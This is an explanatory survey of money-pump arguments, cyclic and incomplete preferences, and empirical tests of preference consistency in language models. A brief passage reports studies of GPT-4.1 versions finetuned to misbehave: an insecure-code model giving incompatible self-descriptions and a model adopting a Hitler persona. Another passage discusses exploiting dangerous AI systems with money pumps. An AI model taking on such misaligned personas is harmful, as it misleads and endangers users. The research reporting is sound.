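A majority cycle can also come from an agent that follows a transitive ranking in every sample, but not always the same one. Suppose that for each answer it draws one of Condorcet's three rankings at random, with equal probability: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. As with the three wordings earlier, it then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, so weak stochastic transitivity fails.

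Mixtures can't produce just any percentages. For up to five options, Song and colleagues give a condition that holds exactly when some mixture of strict rankings fits the choice probabilities:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1 for every three options.

Condorcet's mixture just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each choice in the cycle had a probability of 70%, the sum would be 1.1 and no mixture could produce those probabilities. For the agent that repeats its cycle every time, the sum is 2. Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee that a mixture fits either. Probabilities of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C satisfy it, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2.

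Song and colleagues tested both conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models chose between simple gambles taken from experiments on human transitivity, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The researchers collected 60,000 choices, using five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the amounts and chances, both orders of each pair and ten random seeds. They then used Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models account for the same data, to look for substantial evidence that the choices broke either condition.

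They found it in only 11 of 600 comparisons, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from the versions that Meta had further trained for chat or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Overall, the mixture was the better account for nine of the ten models.

A good fit to the mixture doesn't show that a model has stable preferences, or even that it ranks the gambles. An agent that flips a coin for every pair also satisfies the mixture condition, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So does an agent that always picks the first gamble, because the researchers pooled the two orders and each gamble comes first, and is therefore chosen, half the time.

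### Testing for several rankings

Until recently, most researchers treated the cycles in a language model's answers as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. They asked the models to compare every pair of items within four sets of 50. The questions were which city has more people, which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma. They asked each question in four wordings, with the options in both orders and labelled with random letters.

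Their test measures how far P(A, C) falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, averaged over all groups of three items. To estimate the shortfall that noise alone would produce, they computed each item's average share of wins and fitted a curve in which the probability of choosing the better item never falls as the gap between the two items' shares grows. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. The comparison is approximate because the gap in win shares reliably tracks the gap in scores only when the scores are fairly close together.

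The models fell short by more than the simulations in nearly every case. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so it did not come from pooling different prompts. Its size varied a great deal. The typical excess was about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is detectable but negligible.

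Chawla and colleagues base the test on the claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, in which each option has a score plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution. Economists commonly use the term more broadly, for any model in which the agent draws a set of values at random and picks the option with the highest value. Under that definition the claim is false. The restaurant example violates strong stochastic transitivity through unequal noise alone, and Condorcet's mixture, which is also a random utility model in the broad sense, violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

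The test rules out one ranking with equal noise, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the results. Some individual cases rule out more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If those majorities are genuine, no Thurstone model with independent noise can produce them, whatever the standard deviations. The average shortfall combines such cycles with milder failures of the strong version.

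To test whether several rankings fit better than one, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and some chance of choosing at random. They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. Human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas divided into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. The first favoured children and pregnant women, and the second favoured doctors and executives. The models' estimates are below, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

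| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

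Estimates close to 5 are the least certain because the procedure allows at most five rankings and, in trials on artificial data, recovered five less reliably than four or fewer.

In eight of the 28 cases the estimate is 1.00, yet the models' answers still fall short of strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would predict. Something other than a mixture must explain those cases. Unequal noise might explain them, as might noise that affects related items together, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate from multiple rankings.

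Predictions give the mixture better support. When the researchers hid all the answers about some pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases. The largest gains came on half-lives and the runaway car. On jokes the gain was small or absent, although five of the seven models appeared to rank the jokes in more than one way.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Models appeared to hold several rankings of cities by population, even though populations can be looked up. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. About 14% of the groups of three that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 6%. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items. They apply the idea of plural values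 only to questions that call for a value judgment, including those about jokes and the runaway car.

They also compare a language model to a parliament whose members each hold a consistent view, but each sample in their data answers only one question, so none shows a complete ranking. Asking about all three pairs in one conversation could help test the comparison. If a model with Condorcet's mixture chose one ranking and kept it throughout a conversation, its answers would never form a cycle. If it chose a new ranking for every question, its answers would form a cycle a third of the time, more often than coin flips would.

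### Contradictions between samples

Giving different answers to the same question isn't always a fault. Graham and colleagues note that the question may be ambiguous, so the model reads it differently in different samples, or the model may be indifferent between answers and have to pick one. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. The model could answer in its own words, so if it found a question unclear, it could say so each time and count as consistent.

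Each model answered each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The spread of answers over these positions gives an effective number of positions, calculated like the effective number of rankings. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions.

The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each gave a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers then tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had been finetuned, meaning trained further on a small, specialised set of examples. Safety researchers build such models to study misbehaviour. A version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while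 the original GPT-4.1 gave one.

Another finetuned model had learned facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier work described it as taking on Hitler's persona, and it often names him when asked who it is. But Graham and colleagues found that it is equally likely to name him when users ask who they themselves are. A model with a stable persona would distinguish itself from the user. Safety researchers usually measure how often a finetuned model gives misaligned answers, but this rate can be the same for a model with one stable bad character and a model that switches between several.

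Some of the contradictions may come from damage to the models' abilities. The insecure-code model scored 16 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a test of school mathematics, and another very inconsistent model scored 20 points lower. Most of the others scored no lower than GPT-4.1 but still contradicted themselves more often. For two of the models, the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the training data in equal parts, and consistency returned to normal, though they ran only a few such trials.

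The standard models' low scores don't establish that the models are coherent, because the researchers chose the questions themselves, and what they consider a clear-cut answer largely matches what developers train chatbots to say. The sorting of answers seems reliable, since a much smaller model agreed with Claude Opus 4.8 92% of the time on whether a set of answers expressed one position or several.

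In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues separated variation between samples from variation between prompts. They asked each model 20 short questions, each presented in three ways (for example, neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat), and sampled each version 20 times. When a model's answers varied noticeably, the spread among answers to the same prompt was several times larger than the extra spread from changing the prompt.

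## How can an agent with cyclic preferences avoid exploitation?

Some cycles in an agent's answers are noise, but others remain however often a tester repeats the questions. An agent whose preferences really are cyclic can avoid exploitation if earlier offers affect how it answers later ones. Looking ahead stops the simplest money pump, but a trader can design others that work on agents with foresight.

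### The classic money pump

The professor prefers a full professorship (A) to an associate professorship (B), B to an assistant professorship (C), and C to A. He holds A, and the dean makes him up to three offers at $20 each, stopping if he refuses one.

| Offer | He gives up | He gets | Why he accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | he prefers C to A | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | he prefers B to C | $40 |
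| 3 | B | A | he prefers A to B | $60 |

The dean can then begin again. The pump depends on several assumptions:

- The professor looks only one step ahead and treats every offer as if it were the last.
- He ignores his past. At the third offer, it makes no difference to him that he had A a moment ago.
- The dean knows the cycle and its direction. If he had started by offering B for A, the professor would have refused.
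- The professor will pay at least a little for anything he prefers.
- His preferences stay the same throughout.

An online forum post, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects to the first two, and *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that the classic version isn't very convincing. Planning doesn't help the professor if he ignores what he will want later. He could decide at the start to accept two trades and stop at B. But once he has B, he would rather pay another $20 for A, so he abandons the plan and loses the $60 anyway.

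The classic pump also needs a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, considers a climber who can't tell similar peaks apart. He is indifferent between Mont Blanc and Monte Rosa, and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. No single swap between neighbours earns the trader a fee. In 2010 Gustafsson proposed selling such a person three tickets, each of which gives a different peak depending on which of three events happens:

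| Ticket | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| 2 | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
| 3 | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

Ticket 2 is as good as ticket 1 under the first two events and better under the third, so the climber prefers it. For the same reason he prefers ticket 3 to ticket 2 and ticket 1 to ticket 3, which gives the trader a strict cycle. Mongin replies that preferences may depend on the events themselves. If the events are the climber's possible fitness levels next year, he may find all three climbs equally dull when very fit and equally horrible when unfit. He then has a strict preference under only one event, and the tickets form no cycle.

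### Looking ahead

A professor who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one.

1. At the third offer he would swap B for A, since he prefers A even with $60 gone.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A and $60 less. He prefers C with $20 less, so he would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with C and $20 less. He prefers that to A, so he accepts.

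The agent trades once and stops. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one, so he has suffered no sure loss. He would have preferred B with $40 less, but he knows he would have kept trading after reaching it.

The dean can get round this by repeating any offer the professor refuses, up to three offers in all, as in the pump from *Money Pump with Foresight*. The professor will accept whatever the third offer is, because nothing comes after it. If he holds C at the second offer, refusing B only means taking it at the third, so he accepts B at once and then takes A, ending with $60 less. If he refuses the first offer, the dean repeats it, and the professor ends with B and $40 less. He prefers A with $60 less to B with $40 less, so he accepts all three offers and loses $60.

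This reasoning requires him to trust his own later judgment even after he has made a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid that requirement with the upfront pump, the scheme in which the dean first offers to go away for $20, then offers B and finally C. Their argument for paying has two steps:

1. Suppose the last offer could come up without any mistake on the professor's part. He would then take C, and he would have known this when he refused B. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B was a mistake. The last offer can therefore come up only after a mistake.
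2. Suppose the offer of B could come up without a mistake. Refusing it would then be the mistake, so he would take B. He would have known this when he refused to pay the $20. But he prefers A with $20 less to B, so refusing to pay was a mistake.

The dean can also raise the price. If he adds three offers to the start of the series (A for $40, B for $20 and C for $20), the same reasoning leads the professor to pay $40 at once. Each further set of three offers adds $20 to the price. With about 150,000 announced offers, the price passes $1 million, and the professor pays all of it at the first offer. This works only if his preferences among the contracts don't change as he gets poorer. Gustafsson thinks the amount doesn't matter, since any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality.

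### Keeping to a plan

A resolute professor plans at the start to refuse every offer, follows the plan and so keeps A. The critical moment is the last offer of the upfront pump, when he can have C instead of A. Gustafsson asks what could make the professor refuse it, finds six answers in the literature, and rejects them all. Five of the six apply to the professor.

| What makes him keep A | Gustafsson's objection | Fresh choices still cyclic? |
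|---|---|---|
| He prefers C but takes A anyway | It is irrational to act against one's own overall preference | yes |
| Adopting the plan changes his preferences, so he now prefers A | If he has to drop the cycle to be safe, the cycle was the problem | no, while the change lasts |
| Adopting the plan makes him unable to take C | He can still take C, and if he couldn't, he would face a different set of offers | yes |
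| A higher-level wish to be steadfast overrides his preference for C | That wish belongs among his ordinary preferences | yes |
| "C, having broken my plan" is a worse option to him than plain C | Having made a plan is no reason to keep it once its purpose is gone | yes |

Under the sixth version, the agent keeps to a plan only when it has no preference for departing from it. This doesn't help the professor, who always has a preference.

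In reply to the first objection, defenders of resolute choice point out that the professor does better by following the plan than without one, because he would otherwise have paid $20 for A. Gustafsson grants that this is a good reason to adopt the plan, but not to keep to it. When the last offer comes, the professor no longer risks paying $20, and he can choose C, which he prefers to A. A wish not to be a victim fails for a similar reason. In the classic pump, the professor has already given up A when he considers buying it back, and that loss is the same whatever he does next.

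Both sides agree that keeping to the plan protects the professor's money. They disagree about whether rationality applies to each act separately or to a whole course of action. *Money Pump with Foresight* suggests that it applies to each act, so rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute. The paper also questions whether being open to exploitation proves that an agent is irrational.

Another objection is that a resolute professor no longer has cyclic preferences, because if he refuses C and keeps A, he seems to prefer A to C. But his choices still form the cycle when he is offered each pair of contracts on its own. He refused C after two other offers, so the refusal reflects how he handles a series of offers.

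The objection succeeds only against the version in which the plan changes the professor's preferences. In that version, he prefers C to A before he adopts the plan and A to C afterwards, so his preferences are transitive while the plan lasts but not stable. Gustafsson would count this change as a success for the money-pump argument. He says the same about experiments in which people did not let others pump them indefinitely, since people who revise their preferences to escape a pump have learned what the argument is meant to teach.

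In 2017, Ahmed proposed a related rule called self-regulation. Where possible, the agent avoids any step that could lead to an outcome it would reject if it could choose directly among all the outcomes on offer. The professor would never pick "A with $20 less" from a list that included A, so he refuses to pay the dean to go away. Ahmed argues that even if backward reasoning shows such agents to be irrational, they still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. He also describes a more elaborate pump with chance events that he says makes self-regulating agents pay.

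### A transitive agent that a trader can exploit

Exploitation doesn't require a cycle. The gambler, which adds $1 million to the value of any gamble that is sure to pay something, is transitive but exploitable because its preferences violate the independence axiom. So do the preferences many people have in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, given here in dollars:

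| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Common preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | option 1 |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | option 2 |

The two choices differ only in the payoff in 89 cases out of 100. Both options pay $1 million in those cases in the first choice, and both pay nothing in the second. According to the axiom, a part that both options share shouldn't affect the preference between them. The gambler has the common preferences, since it values the options at $2 million and $1.39 million in the first choice, and at $110,000 and $500,000 in the second.

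A pump from *Money-Pump Arguments* exploits anyone with these preferences who chooses step by step. The gambler holds a ticket that depends on a coin. Heads gives it an 11% chance of $1 million, and tails gives it the risky option from the first choice. The seller announces two offers:

1. Before the toss, the gambler may pay $1 to make the seller go away.
2. If it doesn't pay, the seller will offer a swap after the toss for $2. After heads the gambler can have a 10% chance of $5 million, and after tails it can have $1 million for certain.

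The gambler knows that it would accept the swap either way. Before the toss, its ticket gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The swaps leave these chances unchanged and only cost the gambler $2. It therefore pays $1 at the start, although it could have kept the ticket without paying by refusing every offer.

The earlier pump with a die depended on the gambler preferring a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million. Someone can make Allais's two choices without having a similar preference between the parts of the gambles that differ, so that simpler pump may not apply. The pump with a coin requires only the two common preferences and a dislike of paying $2 rather than $1 for the same chances. But a gambler that planned to refuse every offer and kept to the plan would keep its ticket and its dollar.

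Avoiding exploitation doesn't require all of expected utility theory either. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death for the second bar. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires that a small enough risk be acceptable. Gustafsson can show only that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. This isn't quite exploitation, because the seller does have to remove the risk. He also cites a rule for ranking gambles that violates only continuity, and an agent who follows it can't be pumped for a sure loss.

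### Two meanings of "pumpable" in economics

Economists who study money pumps usually work with purchase records instead of series of offers. They use two tests of whether a trader could have profited from what a shopper bought.

The first test looks for cycles. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if these comparisons rank basket X at least as high as basket Y, directly or through other baskets, she never buys Y when X is strictly cheaper. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that, by Afriat's 1967 theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function makes every basket she bought the best one she could afford. The money pump index, introduced by Echenique and colleagues in 2011, measures the share of spending that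 a trader could extract by exploiting violations. It is positive exactly when GARP fails, and therefore exactly when the purchases can't come from utility maximisation.

The second test is stricter. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, imagine a trader who sells the shopper each basket when she wants it, at the current prices, but buys the same baskets in a different order. If the trader can't profit from any order, the purchases are cyclically monotone. This holds exactly when the shopper has a quasilinear utility function, meaning she maximises the value of the basket minus its price, with every dollar worth the same to her.

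Two shoppers, Ann and Bob, show the difference. Bob's purchases are an example from Lanier and colleagues, with apples and pears as the two goods.

| Shopper | Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | $3 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $7 | $4 |
| Ann | 2 | $1 | $1 | 1 apple, 1 pear | $2 | $3 |
| Bob | 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
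| Bob | 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

A trader can extract $2 each from Ann and Bob by buying the two baskets in the opposite order. The trader gains $1 from Bob in each week, and gains $3 from Ann in the first week but loses $1 to her in the second.

Bob violates GARP. Each week he turned down the other basket although it was cheaper, so he reveals a strict preference for each basket over the other. His money pump index is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

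Ann satisfies GARP, because in the second week she spent $2 and the larger basket cost $3. Her index is zero. Her purchases fit a utility function that gives three points for each apple, three for the first pear and one for each further pear. Her first-week basket scores 9, the most she could get for $7, and her second-week basket scores 6, the most she could get for $2.

The trader profits from Ann because a dollar was worth more to her in the second week. She bought her extra apple when apples cost $3, and the trader can replace it a week later for $1. If she lives from paycheck to paycheck, she couldn't have waited. She paid the market price and got the best basket she could afford each week, so the trader's $2 profit isn't evidence that her preferences are incoherent.

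Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can extract equals the least quasilinear utility the shopper could have wasted, whatever her true utility function. Suppose the extra apple is worth $2 to Ann. She wasted $1 by buying it for $3 in the first week and another $1 by not buying it for $1 in the second. If it is worth $2.50 to her, she wasted $0.50 and $1.50, which is still $2 in total.

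### How many cycles, and how much they cost

The number of cycles in an agent's preferences doesn't measure how much a trader could extract. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, describes a shopper whose three purchases, costing $11, $9 and $15, form three cycles.

| Purchases in the cycle | Trader's gain | Spending in the cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $5 | $20 | 25% |
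| 2 and 3 | $3 | $24 | 12.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $7 | $35 | 20% |

The average share is about 19.2%. This shopper has three times as many cycles as Bob but a slightly lower index. The gains can't be added up to $15, because the cycles share the same purchases. By reordering all three, a trader can extract at most $7.

The number of possible cycles also grows very quickly with the number of purchases. With 25 purchases there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, and one inconsistency may produce many cycles. Kader mentions a 2026 proposal by Caradonna to count only independent cycles, which excludes any cycle forced by others.

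If the professor would pay at most one cent a swap, he would lose three cents in the classic money pump instead of $60, even though his preferences form the same cycle. Counting cycles in a language model's choices between two options measures how often its preferences conflict. To find out how much the model could lose through these conflicts, a researcher would also have to ask what it would give up to get one option instead of the other.

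### Is a language model with cyclic preferences pumpable?

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that programs that predict the next word must have preferences that are intransitive "and so money pumpable". Goldstein imagines a model whose answers reflect four possible rankings of three actions.

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

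The rankings that place A above B have a total weight of 60%, as do those that place B above C and those that place C above A. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

This first step depends on the weights. If a single ranking had more than half of the weight, it would win every comparison, and the model's answers would be transitive. Goldstein requires the model to spread its weight over enough rankings, which he expects to be common. He adds that two rankings are enough for a cycle when a model samples its answers at random, but this isn't true of every pair of rankings. A model that mixes the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B always puts A first, so it can never produce a cycle of the three.

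Whether a given model has cyclic preferences is therefore an empirical question. Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but these don't prove that preferences are cyclic, since majority choices can still follow one ranking.

Even when the cycle is real, the second step assumes that the model answers every offer as a fresh choice, without using a record of earlier trades. Goldstein has a trader ask the model whether it would pay a small price for A rather than B, for B rather than C, and for C rather than A. The model loses money if it says yes each time, which it will do only if the assumption holds. In his main argument, Goldstein builds in the assumption by making each question a separate prompt. He acknowledges that a model could in principle be coherent within one conversation, where its earlier answers are part of the prompt, and he compares such a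 model to a resolute chooser.

Some real uses of language models would satisfy the assumption. If a company has a model approve purchases and starts a new conversation for each request, losses add up in the company's account, but the model has no record of them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model's choices follow a standard money pump, the other party to a deal can extract wealth from the person the model acts for. That danger is greatest when nobody compares one trade with the next. An ordinary program could make this comparison by listing past holdings and refusing to return to any of them at a loss. The model's preferences would still be cyclic, but the classic pump would fail at the third trade.

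A record in the conversation doesn't guarantee safety, since a model may ignore it. Foresight doesn't guarantee safety either, because an agent that reasons backwards and disregards its past will pay in the upfront pump. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from dangerous AI systems. But a system that carries out long plans needs a record of what it has done, and it could use that record to refuse the trade that completes the pump.

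## How can an agent with gaps in its preferences avoid exploitation?

An agent with cyclic preferences may have to act against one of those preferences to avoid exploitation. An agent with a preferential gap can avoid it more easily, because its preferences permit a losing series of trades but never require one.

### The pump against incomplete preferences

An agent with a preference gap owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar (A+). It prefers A+ to the egg alone (A), but has no preference between A+ and a wedding album (B), or between B and A. In the money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent may swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up a dollar poorer.

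This pump is weaker than the ones that work against the professor, because the agent could just as well have stopped at B. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires a pump to show that the agent would end up paying, and this one shows only that it might. Gustafsson therefore adds principles of caution. Roughly, an agent should avoid a position from which it could end up worse off but not better off, even if it could still make a harmless choice once there. Critics find this unintuitive, since the agent can accept the first swap and decline the second.

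Under decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's principle that only the options still available matter, the agent may choose either B or A after the first swap. An agent that always chooses B therefore breaks no requirement and never makes the losing trade, so the principle doesn't settle the dispute over whether preference gaps make an agent exploitable. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) concede in a note to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic ones.

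### Thornley's argument that no theorem requires completeness

Thornley argued that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation supports that claim.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility | It doesn't mention losses |
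| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

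A critic answered that such a theorem is easy to prove and offered one. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for every switch from one state of the world to another, and no round trip has a total price above zero. If the agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, someone would have to pay it to move from C to A. Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it only rules out cycles. The proof assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. The two agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake.

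Money-pump arguments aren't theorems in Thornley's sense, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends every axiom of expected utility theory with such arguments. But Thornley points out that its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so a weakness in the argument for completeness also weakens the others.

### Planning with gaps

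Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so it stops at B. He also argues that the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and it likes Y less than X. The rule requires Z, which would go against a preference only if the agent liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, it would like both less than X, and if it had foreseen the offers, it would have taken X.

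In some series of choices, the agent has to consider more than the options it has already turned down. Let B+ be the album plus a dollar, and suppose the agent has no preference between either version of the album and either version of the egg.

- A trader offers A+. If the agent declines, he offers B+, and if it declines again, it must choose between A and B. Declining B+ can look harmless, because the agent has no preference between B+ and A. But by then it has turned down both A+ and B+, so the rule forbids both remaining options.
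- The agent holds A. It may swap A for B, and then B for A+. If it refuses the first swap, it keeps A and misses A+, although it hasn't turned down anything better beforehand.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, deals with both cases by having the agent choose among whole plans. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts:

1. The agent lists the plans still open to it and strikes out every plan it likes less than another. It then strikes out any plan that it ranks exactly equal to one already struck out, and repeats this until nothing changes.
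2. Among the survivors, it drops any plan that it liked less than another plan open at an earlier step. It may follow any plan that is left.

At the start of Chang's pump, the agent rules out ending with A, because keeping A+ is better. It may keep A+ or end with B. If it swaps A+ for B, the first part of the rule would allow both B and A at the next step, but the second part excludes A. In the series that ends with A+, the agent rules out keeping A and so accepts the first swap.

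Indifference affects which options the agent strikes out only when its preferences aren't transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a gap between A and C. It strikes out B because it prefers A, and then C because it is indifferent between B and C. Petersen can allow such agents because his main results need only strong acyclicity, Suzumura's condition for preferences that can be completed.

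He calls an agent "unexploitable" if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent that might drift from A+ to B to A is unexploitable in this sense but not opportunistic. Being unexploitable is therefore a weaker condition than avoiding exploitation as defined earlier, which also rules out losses that an agent's preferences merely permit.

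| How the agent chooses | Result |
|---|---|
| One offer at a time, using only the first part of the rule | Nothing forces it into a sure loss, even without foresight |
| Picks a plan afresh at each step, using the full rule | Opportunistic. With chance events, this requires that their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Reasons backwards from the last offer, using only the first part | Not always opportunistic |
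| Reasons backwards, using the full rule | Opportunistic, even when probabilities depend on its later plans |
| Adopts a plan and keeps to it, as a resolute chooser does | Opportunistic, because it never carries out a plan that was worse from the start |

Except in the first row, the results assume that the agent knows the structure of the whole series, including the chances involved. The results with chance events also assume that it has precise probabilities, and some require its preferences to stay the same throughout. The results therefore don't cover a trader who can reverse the agent's ranking by rewording an offer. Within these limits, Petersen has proved that incomplete preferences don't force the agent into losses.

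### Do agents gain by closing their gaps?

Even if an agent can avoid losses, it might do better by filling the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it would, reversing a position Wentworth took four years earlier. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
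|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function can represent these preferences, because treating the two gaps as ties would make mushroom and pepperoni equal. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer to end up with pepperoni.

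Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract in which each member of the pair gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose that a quarter of the time the pair has mushroom pizza and is offered anchovy, and the rest of the time it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
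| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his veto, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David loses if both simply give up their vetoes. If they instead use a random draw with the right probabilities, they eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both gain. Whatever the result of the draw, the pair's joint preferences over the three toppings then fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to close them, and that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable.

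Wentworth and Lorell list several difficulties. John and David consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade, and they also need to agree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the mismatch in foresight could still be realistic if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a system that later trades without looking ahead.

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps. An agent that looks ahead can discard any series of trades that ends worse than another available series and choose freely among the rest. If it knows that trading for anchovy leads to pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom. If it doesn't know this, it never learns that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who does know might close the gaps or might prefer to keep them.

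Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. If accepting B gives the agent a 50% chance of being offered A+, and it would take that offer with probability p, then accepting B is a gamble that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent compares this gamble with A and never picks an option it likes less than the other.

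A critic thought that the agent should still never choose A, because the gamble can't turn out worse than A and may turn out better. This treats a gap like a tie. Francis and Gustafsson show that the principle behind it leads to cycles. Take three gambles that depend on which of three equally likely events happens:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | B | A |
| 2 | A | A+ | B |
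| 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 under the first event, and the agent has no preference between their outcomes under the other two events, so the principle favours gamble 1 over gamble 2. For the same reason, it favours gamble 2 over gamble 3, and gamble 3 over gamble 1.

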